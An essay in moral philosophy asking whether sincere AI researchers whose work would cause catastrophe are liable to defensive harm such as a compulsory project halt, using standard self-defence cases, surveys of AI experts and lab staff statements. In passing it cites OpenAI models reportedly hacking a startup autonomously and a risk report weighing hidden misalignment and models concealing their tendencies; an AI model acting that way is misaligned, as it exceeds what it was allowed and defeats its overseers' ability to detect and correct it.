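# Whether sincere AI researchers would be liable to defensive harm under the culpability, moral-status, causal and responsibility accounts

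## What it means to be liable to defensive harm

The ethics of defensive harm asks when and why one person may harm another to avert a threat. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts that the victim of a would-be murderer may fight back, and may kill if nothing less will save him. There is less agreement about cases where the person who poses the threat is blameless. For example, a careful driver loses control of a well-maintained car, or a frightened householder mistakes a harmless stranger for a killer, and an innocent person will die unless someone stops them. Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1970s, and they disagree in particular about whether the driver and the householder keep the ordinary right against harm or can lose it without having done anything blameworthy.

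The same question arises for AI researchers. Suppose a researcher believes in good faith that her work is safe, but the system she is building will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it. Suppose also that a government closes the project by law and doesn't compensate her for her losses. Whether the government has wronged her depends largely on whether she was *liable* to those losses. Philosophers have given four main accounts of what makes a person liable.

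### Three ways to justify a harm

People have strong rights not to be killed or injured, and on the standard view those rights explain why killing and injuring are wrong. Anyone who defends a use of force must therefore explain how it is consistent with the rights of the person it is used against.

One explanation of why it can be permissible to harm someone in defense is that she is liable to the harm. This means that she has no right, in the circumstances, against a harm that would avert a threat, so the harm does not wrong her. In the stock example, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021), a jealous man sets out to murder someone who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. Killing the attacker saves one life and ends another, so the number of lives saved cannot justify it. The victim may throw the grenade because the attacker has no right against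 it.

A lesser-evil justification overrides a person's right not to be harmed but does not remove it. For example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side-track where it will kill one workman. If she may divert it, that is because doing so prevents far greater harm than it causes. The workman has done nothing and keeps his right. Because the right remains, a slight gain would not be enough to justify harming him, and many people think that those who suffer such harms have a claim to compensation. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, Jeff McMahan (2005) uses *infringe* for acting against someone's right with justification and *violate* for doing so without it.

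More controversially, some philosophers recognise an agent-relative permission to give extra weight to one's own life or the lives of those close to one. On this view, a mother may kill a blameless person whose fall would otherwise crush her child, but a passing stranger may not. Judith Jarvis Thomson rejects this idea in *Self-Defense* (1991), arguing that whatever a person may do to save her own life, she may surely do to save someone else's.

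The moral position of the person harmed differs greatly across these cases. The jealous attacker cannot complain, has no claim to compensation and may not fight back. Kimberly Kessler Ferzan (2012), in *Culpable Aggression*, adds that outsiders may side only with the defender, and that the number of attackers does not matter, so a defender may kill as many culpable attackers as he needs to. David Clark (2025), in *Mistaken Defense and the Unbundling of Rights*, questions whether all these consequences must occur together. Clark holds that a bluffer who waves an unloaded gun can keep the right not to be harmed while losing the benefits that usually come with it, such as the standing to complain or to claim compensation. For someone who stands to lose money or a project, those benefits may be most of what is at stake.

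Liability is also distinct from desert. McMahan points out that if a person deserves a harm, there is a reason to inflict it even when nobody needs to suffer, whereas if she is merely liable to it, her liability gives no one a reason to harm her once the threat is gone. So calling a researcher liable would not mean that she ought to suffer for what she did.

### Losing a right, or never having had it

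Many writers describe liability as forfeiture, meaning that the attacker had the same right against being harmed as everyone else and lost it by attacking. Others think the right never covered such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kaila Draper holds that our rights have built-in exceptions, so nobody ever had a right against being killed while trying to commit murder. Victor Tadros goes further and compares liability with tax. A taxpayer has a duty to bear the cost even though she has not forfeited a right to all her income through anything she did. In this broader sense, a person is liable to a harm whenever she has a duty to bear it, however that duty arose.

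Thomson notes that some people take forfeiture to require fault by definition, and she avoids that dispute by asking only whether a person *lacks* the right, not how he came to lack it. Her wording is safer for the case of a sincere researcher, because "forfeit" sounds like an accusation and can make the claim that a blameless person is liable seem contradictory before anyone has argued for or against it.

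### Facts, evidence and blame

An act can be permissible given what the agent had reason to believe and yet wrong given the facts. Saba Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, takes the standard terms for this distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming that what the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe were true.

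One of Thomson's examples, which she uses to make a point about intentions, also shows that an act can be permissible judged by the facts but wrong judged by the agent's evidence. Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner and buys a substance he takes for poison, but it is in fact the only cure for her illness. He may give it to her judged by the facts, but not judged by his evidence (supposing, say, that the label identified it as poison). The careful but mistaken researcher is in the opposite position, since her evidence supports going ahead and the facts do not. Sincerity alone is not enough to put her in that position, because she may sincerely believe that her system is safe while her test results indicate otherwise. Her act is then wrong by the evidence as well as by the facts.

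Blame depends on faulty deliberation, so a person who did something terrible on excellent evidence is usually not to blame. Thomson says such a person has an excuse, meaning that he ought not to have done what he did but is not at fault, or is less at fault, for doing it. An excuse is weaker than a permission, which means the act was not wrong.

Moral responsibility requires less than blameworthiness. Michael Otsuka counts a person as responsible for a threat if she is of sound mind, in control of her actions and aware that what she is doing is dangerous. Bazargan places responsibility and blame on a single scale. People at the lower end knowingly put others' rights at risk for their own ends, with good evidence that doing so is permissible. If things go badly, they bear a little responsibility for the result. People further up are culpable, or blameworthy, because their conduct shows that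 they gave too little weight to moral reasons that should have stopped them. Everyone who is culpable is therefore responsible, but many responsible people are not culpable, and the difficulty about honest researchers is that they may be among them.

### From a halted project to a killing

Writers on self-defence nearly always discuss killing, although a person can be liable to much less. McMahan says that liability extends to other kinds of harmful treatment and that, for simplicity, he discusses only killing. Defensive harm ranges from being forced to stop work or losing money without compensation to physical injury and death. The question about AI researchers mainly concerns the lower end of this range, the kind of loss a lawful authority might impose.

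Proposals for powers of this kind already exist in the United States. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models hacked the startup Hugging Face autonomously, without OpenAI intending it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill with a more demanding test. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could halt a model only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

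Both proposals depend on how dangerous a system is, not on whether its makers are at fault or have lost any right. A halt under either proposal could be justified as the lesser evil as easily as by liability. Liability does affect whether the people who lose by the halt have a complaint and whether anyone owes them compensation.

Liability is always liability to some amount of harm, so a person may keep her right against being killed but have no right against a much smaller harm. Verdicts about killing therefore do not automatically apply to smaller harms. When a philosopher appeals to our reluctance to see a blameless person die, some of that reluctance may also be about the death rather than the blamelessness.

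### Necessity and proportionality

Even if someone is liable to defensive harm, harming her is permissible only if the harm is proportionate and necessary. Whether a particular person or body has the authority to impose that harm is a separate question.

Proportionality limits how much harm a defender may do to protect a given good. If Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only by killing her with a flamethrower, Victoria must put up with the slap, even though Angela is plainly in the wrong. Thomson makes the same point about killing a thief to keep your wallet or hat, and she derives it from the fact that some rights are more stringent than others. She thinks an aggressor's fault makes no difference when one life is set against another, and that it cannot justify killing over a hat. She leaves open whether fault matters in between,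 as when an aggressor will take your left foot unless you kill him.

McMahan distinguishes two tests of proportionality, because defensive measures often harm people besides the one who poses the threat. *Narrow* proportionality limits how much harm each liable person is liable to. *Wide* proportionality concerns harm to everyone else, whose rights are intact, and requires the good achieved to exceed that harm substantially. If a victim throws a grenade that will injure both his attacker and an innocent bystander, the attacker's injury falls under the narrow test and the bystander's under the wide one. A compulsory halt to an AI project would raise both questions, because its costs would fall on the researchers, who may or may not be liable, and on a clinic that relied on the system, whose patients have endangered nobody.

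Necessity requires a defender to choose, among the means that would work, the one that does least morally weighted harm. Thomson says that if a driver is trying to run you down and you could stop him by shouting that you will blow up his truck, you ought to shout and not fire. Only means the defender actually has count (an expert karate chop does not if he never learned karate), and their chances of success matter too. Suppose that killing an attacker has a 0.9 chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 0.1 chance. Most people would say that killing is necessary. If breaking his arm had a 0.7 chance, the answer would be much less clear. With AI the uncertainty would be larger, since the gentler measure might be a delay for outside testing, and nobody could reliably estimate how much danger the delay would remove.

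Philosophers disagree about whether necessity is part of liability or a separate condition on defensive harm. Suppose a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, not knowing that the victim has a parachute and could escape safely. *Internalists*, including McMahan, hold that nobody is liable to more harm than it takes to stop the threat, so this gunman is not liable to be shot. *Externalists* hold that his liability depends on his own conduct, whatever the victim's options, though they still think it wrong to shoot him. For a researcher, the dispute is over whether an unnecessary closure would wrong *her*, or would be wrong without giving her a personal grievance.

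### Four standard cases

Much of the argument over liability relies on a few invented cases in which someone is about to kill an innocent person through no fault of their own.

In McMahan's **Conscientious Driver** case, a man keeps his car in good repair and always drives cautiously and alertly. One day, freak circumstances send the car out of control towards a pedestrian, who will die unless she blows up the car with him in it. He knew, as all drivers do, that driving carries a tiny risk of such an accident. In Bazargan's version, the driver is on her way to the cinema, so the trip is clearly not urgent.

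**Mistaken Resident** comes from Otsuka. A man's car breaks down, and he knocks at the nearest house to ask for a telephone. He does not know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and is thought to be hiding nearby. The frightened resident opens the door, takes the visitor for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The resident's belief is reasonable on the evidence. The visitor has done nothing to deserve the attack, and he can save his life only by killing the resident.

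In Robert Nozick's 1974 case **Falling Person**, the wind blows someone down a well towards a person trapped at the bottom. The trapped person will break her fall and die, and she will survive, unless he first vaporises her with a ray gun. In Thomson's variant, a villain pushes a picnicking man off a cliff towards a sunbather on the deck below, who can shift an awning to deflect him onto the road. The person who falls does nothing in either version.

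**Cell Phone** is also McMahan's case. A villain has secretly rigged a man's phone to detonate a bomb when the man next presses "send", and has tied a victim to the bomb. The victim cannot escape or warn the caller, but has a weapon that could kill him in time. The caller has dialled a number and is about to press the button. He acts freely, and he has no more reason to suspect his phone than anyone else has to suspect theirs.

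The cases differ in ways that are decisive under the rival accounts. The driver chose an activity he knew was slightly dangerous, but he did not aim at anyone. The resident aimed at a particular man, falsely believing that the man had lost his right to life. The caller acted without suspecting any danger, and the falling person did not act.

### Four accounts of liability

All four accounts start from the idea of an *unjust threat*, a threat of harm to people who have a right not to suffer it. They differ over how a person must be connected to such a threat to be liable to defensive harm.

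On the responsibility account, which McMahan and Otsuka defend, a person is liable if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if she is blameless. On the culpability account, which Ferzan defends, a person is liable only if she is to blame for the unjust threat. On the moral-status account, which Jonathan Quong defends, a person is liable if her act is evidence-relative permissible only on the false assumption that others lack a right, or is not permissible at all. On the causal account, which Thomson defends, a person is liable if, unless she is stopped, she will violate someone's right by harming them, whether or not she is at fault or exercising agency.

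## The case to be judged and what AI researchers believe

The four accounts can be compared by applying them to one case. A researcher believes in good faith that her AI work is safe, or at least worth its dangers, but she is mistaken. Unless someone stops her project, the system it produces will kill more than a million people. Stopping it, for example by a compulsory halt, would save them. These assumptions are invented, like the rigged phone in Cell Phone, and nobody has shown that they are true of any real project.

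### Why the case assumes a real catastrophe

Liability to defensive harm requires a real threat, not just the appearance of one. A researcher whose system only looks dangerous is like the visitor in Mistaken Resident, who keeps all his rights however alarming he looks. An authority may be acting reasonably when it closes her project, even though she has not lost any right.

The assumption also determines how to read the probabilities. Suppose 100,000 researchers each run a project on evidence that supports a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. On average, one of those projects causes a catastrophe. The case concerns the researcher who runs that project, whose evidence was as good as everyone else's. Similarly, the question of liability arises for the Conscientious Driver because his car is the one heading for a pedestrian, and nobody thinks that all careful motorists are liable to be blown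 up.

Some philosophers hold that exposing people to a serious risk infringes their rights even if no harm follows. If so, a researcher might be liable to some defensive harm even if her project would have turned out well. But the four accounts are mainly theories about threats of harm, and their implications are clearest when the threat is real.

Nobody knows whether any actual AI project would cause a catastrophe. Engineers can estimate how often a type of valve fails because thousands of valves have failed, but no AI system has yet killed a million people, so there are no past failures of that kind to count. Tests on present systems are an uncertain guide to how their successors will behave, and if a government halts a project, nobody will learn what the project would have done.

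Any verdict on a researcher therefore applies only if her project would cause the catastrophe. If a government halted a hundred projects, each with a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, it would prevent about one catastrophe on average. The other ninety-nine teams would have threatened nobody. They would not be liable to the halt under any of the four accounts, so the government would need some other justification for stopping them.

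### Five researchers

Sincere researchers differ in what they believe and in how well justified their beliefs are. Five hypothetical types cover the differences that matter under the accounts. Each probability is the chance that the researcher's own project ends in catastrophe if nobody stops it.

| Researcher | What she believes the risk is | What her evidence supports | Why she continues |
|---|---|---|---|
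| Careful researcher | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | She has checked and thinks the work is safe |
| Careless researcher | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100, on evidence within her reach | She thinks the work is safe |
| Gambler | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | She thinks the benefits justify the risk |
| Racer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | She thinks others would do the work less safely |
| Unwitting contributor | She has never had reason to consider it | No sign of how others will use her software | She is doing ordinary programming |

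The careful researcher has tested her system thoroughly and invited outsiders to look for faults in it. The careless researcher is just as sincere, but she has not read test results on a shared drive that point to a risk a thousand times greater. Whether she is to blame for her mistake depends on why she didn't read them, which is the problem of culpable ignorance.

The gambler has read results like those and accepts them. She thinks that benefits such as new medicines are worth a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. Her estimate of the danger is about right, so any mistake she makes is about what she may impose on other people. Defenders of the responsibility account argue that a person who knowingly gambles with others' safety should bear the harm if she loses, and this argument applies directly to her.

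The racer would prefer that nobody built the system, but she expects rivals to build it anyway, with less care, and concludes that the world is safer if she builds it first. The case assumes that stopping her project would avert the catastrophe, so, contrary to her fears, her rivals would not cause it in her place. Without that assumption, it would be unclear whether stopping her would avert anything.

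The unwitting contributor might write a library for fast matrix arithmetic that people use for weather forecasts and accounting. Years later, a dangerous AI project relies on it. Like the man in Cell Phone, she acts freely and has no reason to suspect that her act will lead to harm, but in her case many other people's decisions come between her code and the deaths.

The careful researcher and the careless researcher believe that their work is safe. The gambler and the racer do not, but they sincerely believe that it is permissible to take the risk.

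Even the careful researcher's risk is large given how many people are exposed to it. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people amounts to ten expected deaths. The gambler's figure is 10,000 and the racer's is 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, roughly eight billion people, the careful researcher's figure rises to about 80,000. A cautious drive to the cinema carries a tiny fraction of one expected death, so it is unclear how far a verdict on the Conscientious Driver applies to the careful researcher.

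### Whose rights are threatened

A system that would kill people who are now alive clearly threatens their rights. A catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent future generations from existing, but it is hard to see how anyone could violate the rights of people who never exist.

Many theories of self-defence imply that these missing people are irrelevant to liability. Bowen and Goodrich (2025), in *In defense of no one*, attribute this to an assumption they call the Wrong Restriction, which holds that a person is liable to defensive harm for an act only if the act would wrong someone. They find the assumption in Thomson, Quong and Helen Frowe, another leading writer on defensive killing, and argue that it is false.

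Bowen and Goodrich's main example adapts a case of Parfit's. Alma must choose between depleting resources and conserving them. If she depletes them, people will live slightly better for the next century and much worse several centuries from now, though the later lives will still be worth living. Her choice also affects which people will be born, so those who would live in the depleted world would not exist if she conserved. Bowen and Goodrich assume that she ought to conserve, and suppose that she decides to deplete.

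They think some harm to Alma would not wrong her if it would prevent the depletion. They also think the depletion wrongs nobody, because the people it seems to hurt would otherwise never have lived and so are no worse off. If both judgments are right, Alma is liable without wronging anyone, and the Wrong Restriction fails.

Bowen and Goodrich argue that harming Alma is not merely the lesser evil, as a defender of the restriction could claim. Suppose you could stop the depletion by throwing a bomb that would injure either Alma or a bystander, Bea, equally badly. If the good achieved were the only justification, it would not matter which of them you injured, but it seems clear that you should injure Alma. It also seems that you would not owe Alma compensation afterwards, as you might if you had overridden a right of hers.

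A defender of the restriction could also reply, as some philosophers do, that putting a person in a bad state can harm her even if she would not otherwise have existed, or, as a few do, that depletion is not wrong at all. Bowen and Goodrich find these positions too controversial to defend the restriction. They add examples that have nothing to do with who gets born, such as a man who tortures his cat. This example assumes that animals have no rights, which they doubt.

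Bowen and Goodrich propose replacing the Wrong Restriction with the Impermissibility Restriction, on which a person is liable in virtue of an act only if the act is impermissible, all things considered. They judge permissibility by the facts, so a researcher's sincere belief that her work is harmless does not make it permissible in their sense. Impermissibility is only a necessary condition for liability, so the restriction is compatible with McMahan's further requirement that the harm be reasonably foreseeable, which would probably protect the unwitting contributor. The restriction also does not make people liable to serious harm for trivial wrongs, because Bowen and Goodrich hold that nobody is liable to more harm than is proportionate to what she is doing.

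In one of their shorter examples, a woman chooses to cause human extinction. They suggest that many readers will think her choice impermissible because of the value lost. They also suggest that one can imagine the choice wronging nobody, and that she would still have no complaint against some harm that stopped her.

It is difficult to construct an AI disaster as pure as this, because almost any route to extinction would kill or sterilise living people, who have rights. In an ordinary catastrophe, then, the dispute may affect how much harm a researcher is liable to, but not whether she can be liable. If the loss of future generations can make her act more serious, it may also make more harm proportionate. A defender of the Wrong Restriction can still count that loss in a lesser-evil justification, but it cannot add to her liability, because it wrongs no one.

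The dispute matters more for disasters that people survive. Suppose an AI system leaves humanity permanently poorer and less free. After a few generations, everyone alive might exist only because events went as they did, as in Alma's case. Bowen and Goodrich think that Thomson's and Quong's theories need the Wrong Restriction, so it would be hard under those theories to count these later people's losses towards a researcher's liability. They think McMahan could give up the restriction if he substantially revised his view.

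Their argument is weaker for sincere researchers than for Alma. They defend the claim that she is liable by pointing out that she is culpable for an act most of us would agree is seriously wrong. Someone who shares their reaction to Alma might not react the same way to a careful researcher who does not know that she is impoverishing the distant future. The comparison with Bea is also less persuasive when neither person is at fault.

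### What surveys have found

Surveys provide only partial evidence of how common the five types are. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. In late 2023, they asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5%. Across several versions of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

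The median answer of 5% is five thousand times the careful researcher's figure, but Grace and colleagues asked about AI as a whole. A respondent could answer 5% and also believe, perhaps correctly, that her own work on AI that reads X-rays adds nothing to the danger.

A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers a shorter period and a wider range of harms. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the five years to 2030. They answered anonymously over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons and revising their answers if they wished. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Their average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. Assuming practical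 safety measures are in place, they still put five risks above 10%.

In those figures, catastrophic harm means either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the second is a much lower bar. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies, and they surveyed AI experts in general, not only those who build the systems in question. They also mention an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

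Competition between developers is among the five most severe risks in the study, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe. The racer justifies her work by pointing to the race, which the experts regard as one of the main sources of danger.

### What people inside the laboratories have said

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number of signatories as 1,324.

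The signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone down together. They did not give a probability of disaster. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for the means to coordinate later, not for a change of pace now. A researcher could sign while thinking that their current work was entirely safe.

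Individual staff were blunter in September. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that two colleagues publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced models, said senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

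Leaders of other organisations have expressed similar concerns. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September, said he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment. His claim is conditional and leaves open whether anyone will do so.

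Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Nate Soares's critical essay *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) quotes Amodei in September 2026 as calling the chance that things go wrong "not all that high". The remarks need not conflict, since "badly" and "wrong" can cover many outcomes, but that vagueness makes it hard to know what anyone giving such a figure is committed to. Axios also noted that people in AI labs may use 10% as shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

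These are the views of people who chose to speak. Some critics suspect that companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that suits them. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that many serious researchers give far lower figures than Hubinger's, and that some put the risk at effectively zero because they do not think the field is heading towards systems that would pose it.

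A researcher may also distinguish the model she is working on from the models that will follow. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but that he was very worried about alignment in the future. The five researchers' probabilities concern a particular project, so a person who says that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is not automatically a racer. Whether she is one depends on what she works on and whether it brings the dangerous system closer.

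### How good the evidence of safety is

Evidence separates careful researchers from careless ones, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows what one developer could offer. The company argued that severe hidden misalignment, in which a model has harmful tendencies that its makers have failed to detect, was very unlikely in the models the report covered. It also listed reasons it might be wrong, such as that the models might be better at concealing things than it believed, or that their capabilities might change suddenly as they grew. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, noted that the company had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

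METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of AI systems, reviewed that rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They were less impressed by the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

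In November METR reviewed a different part of the report, on AI systems that carry out AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

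None of these ratings comes with a probability, so "low" could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The reason for the rating is more informative. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a researcher can have strong evidence that it is safe without knowing much about its goals. She loses that evidence as models improve, and Jurkovic and colleagues do not think the evidence about misalignment is good enough to replace it. So there may be many careful researchers working on today's weaker systems and very few working on the most capable ones.

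### Which of the five are common

A researcher may carry on because she thinks there is no serious risk, or because she thinks the risk is acceptable. The surveys and public statements suggest that the second opinion is widespread among people who work on the most advanced systems, and that their usual reason is the race with rivals. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but "locked in a race to get there first", in the belief that no rival would act as responsibly. He said that OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had not deeply internalised what was at stake. This is one former employee's judgment of many people, but more than a thousand signatories of the July letter described the same pressure.

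The pure gambler, who would take a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe for the benefits of AI even if she had no rivals, is harder to find in the public record. Many racers may partly share her view, since people who expect AI to cure diseases have a reason to want it soon, whoever builds it.

Some researchers believe there is no real danger, but that belief alone does not show whether they are careful or careless. Someone who builds small models for a narrow purpose may have excellent grounds for it. A frontier researcher who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 has to explain why she is so much more confident than METR's reviewers and many of her own colleagues, whose warnings are easy to find. She might have a good answer, but if she has never considered the question, she resembles the careless researcher. However, nobody has established that the evidence available to her supports a risk estimate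 as high as 1 in 100.

Unwitting contributors are probably the largest group. Every large AI project relies on compilers, databases and mathematical libraries, and many of the people who wrote them have never worked on AI. The surveys did not target them, and most would have little reason to think a question about catastrophic risk concerned their work.

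## The responsibility account and knowingly taken risk

For a person to be liable, the responsibility account requires that they made a choice, but not that they were at fault. It is therefore looser than the culpability account and stricter than the causal one. The rival accounts are easiest to understand by how they differ from it.

Otsuka proposed the responsibility account in 1994, and McMahan developed it. On McMahan's version, a person responsible for an unjust threat is liable only if her action was not justified given the facts (that is, not objectively justified). The Conscientious Driver acts reasonably but without objective justification, because the car is about to go out of control and nobody who knew that would be justified in driving it.

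Otsuka requires the person to be of sound mind, in control, and aware of the danger. *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm* (Burri 2020) cites a later, wider version of the awareness condition, which requires only that the person could foresee that her action might have the kind of result it had. A driver who has never thought about accidents still meets this condition, because he could have foreseen that his driving might cause one.

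McMahan's argument that the driver is liable has four steps:

1. The driver freely set a dangerous machine in motion for his own purposes, knowing that there was a tiny risk of killing someone.
2. The risk came true, and he now threatens a pedestrian who has done nothing to make herself liable.
3. One of them must bear the whole cost, because they cannot divide a death between them.
4. It is fairer for the cost to fall on the person who chose to impose the risk.

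McMahan concedes that the difference between the two people is slight. He thinks that if the pedestrian could save herself with only a minor injury to each of them, she might have to do so, and might wrong the driver by killing him instead. He also concedes that most people have only weak intuitions about the case, so it cannot show which theory is right.

### The researchers whose cases are clearer

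The gambler meets every condition because she knows the risk and goes ahead. Her best defence is that the benefits justify the risk, since McMahan holds that a person who acts with objective justification is not liable. His example is a pilot in a just war whose attack on a military target will kill some civilians as a proportionate side effect. But the gambler's medicines would actually have to be important enough to make a million deaths a proportionate side effect, and her believing that they are is not enough.

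The racer also knows the danger, so she too is liable unless her reasons for racing protect her.

The careless researcher doesn't know the danger, but she could have known. Bazargan discusses a woman whose phone will set off a bomb. If she had read that day's newspaper, she would have learned that terrorists were using phones nearby as triggers. She is not responsible if she had no reason to think skipping the paper was risky, but she would be if the paper were known for regularly warning its readers about such dangers. A shared drive of safety test results is much more like a newspaper known for such warnings.

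The unwitting contributor is not responsible, because she could not foresee the danger. Her distance from the deaths would not by itself exempt her from liability. McMahan imagines an official whose specious legal arguments allow a government to introduce torture. He thinks the official is liable to defensive harm even though someone else does the torturing. A programmer who adapted her library for a project she had reason to think dangerous would resemble that official. In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros (2012) objects that McMahan's responsibility condition excludes too many people from liability. If liability is a duty to bear a loss, as Tadros believes, even the unwitting contributor might have to bear one.

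According to McMahan, a person who is not responsible for the threat she poses keeps all her rights. McMahan (2018) adds that killing her usually cannot be justified as the lesser evil either. But he is discussing killing in self-defence or in defence of another person, and imposing a modest financial loss to save a million people is much easier to justify.

### Whether the careful researcher is like the driver or the caller

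The careful researcher has checked her system as the Conscientious Driver checked his car. She is liable if building the system is like driving, and not liable if it is like pressing "send" in Cell Phone. According to McMahan, the difference is that driving, unlike making a phone call, is a *risk-imposing* type of activity, meaning that people know or can see that it carries some risk of serious harm to others. He leaves open how probable a harm must be to count as foreseeable.

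Her own estimate of 1 in 100,000 does not settle the question. Anyone can assign a small probability of harm to any act, including a phone call, and some people who say "1 in 100,000" simply mean that the harm won't happen.

Burri shows why the line is hard to draw. She replaces the caller with a homeowner who flips his hall light switch, as he does every evening, and by a series of freak coincidences is about to cause a lightning flash that will kill his neighbour. If foreseeable harm means harm that would not surprise us, neither the driver nor the homeowner could foresee it, but if it means harm we can imagine, both could.

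A numerical threshold does not help much either. The risk of walking a gentle dog depends on which other walks we compare it with, and often no comparison is uniquely correct. The same problem arises for the careful researcher, whose project can be compared with all AI projects, with thoroughly tested ones or with those at the frontier.

Burri's solution is to ask whether we may engage in the activity only if we take certain precautions. Drivers must have proper training, slow down in bad weather and stay off the road when they are sleepy. Nobody has comparable duties when flipping a light switch. For you to be responsible, the harm must also come from a danger that those precautions are meant to prevent. If the noise of your engine startles a heart patient and he has a heart attack, you are not responsible, because the duties of careful driving are not meant to prevent that.

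On this test, the careful researcher's precautions are evidence that she is like the driver. She invited outsiders to look for faults because it would have been wrong to build the system without checking it. But this makes her responsible only if the catastrophe comes from the kind of danger she had a duty to check for. Someone who writes software to read X-rays has a duty to make sure it doesn't miss tumours. If the software led to a million deaths in a way nobody could have foreseen, she would be closer to the caller.

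Duties of care depend on what people know, so public warnings about AI affect researchers' duties. Burri imagines that inhaling someone's bad breath can cause lung cancer, but that there is no medical evidence of this yet. A person with bad breath who stops to chat is doing something dangerous, but she is not responsible for the harm. Once doctors publish the evidence, she has a duty to be careful. Frontier researchers are now in that later position, because the surveys, the July open letter and Anthropic's risk report have already made the danger public.

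A warning makes someone more responsible only if it is about her own activity. If the police announced that someone had rigged phones in one city, callers in other countries would be no more responsible than before. General warnings about AI likewise give the X-ray programmer little information about her own work. A frontier researcher has a weak defence if she answers that some serious researchers put the risk near zero, because people can have a duty to take precautions against a credible danger even when experts disagree about it. The more capable the system, the more the careful researcher resembles the driver, and the stronger the case on this account that she is liable to some defensive harm.

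### Whether the people at risk also chose

Some critics point out that the pedestrian made a choice too, since she knew that walking near traffic is dangerous. McMahan agrees that she could have prevented the accident by staying at home, but his argument depends on the fact that the driver exposed her to a risk of serious harm and she imposed no comparable risk on him.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, changes the example so that the pedestrian takes no significant risk by going for a walk. The driver is passing through a very poor village where cars rarely appear. Because there are many villagers and few cars, the driver is much more likely to hit someone than any particular villager is to be hit.

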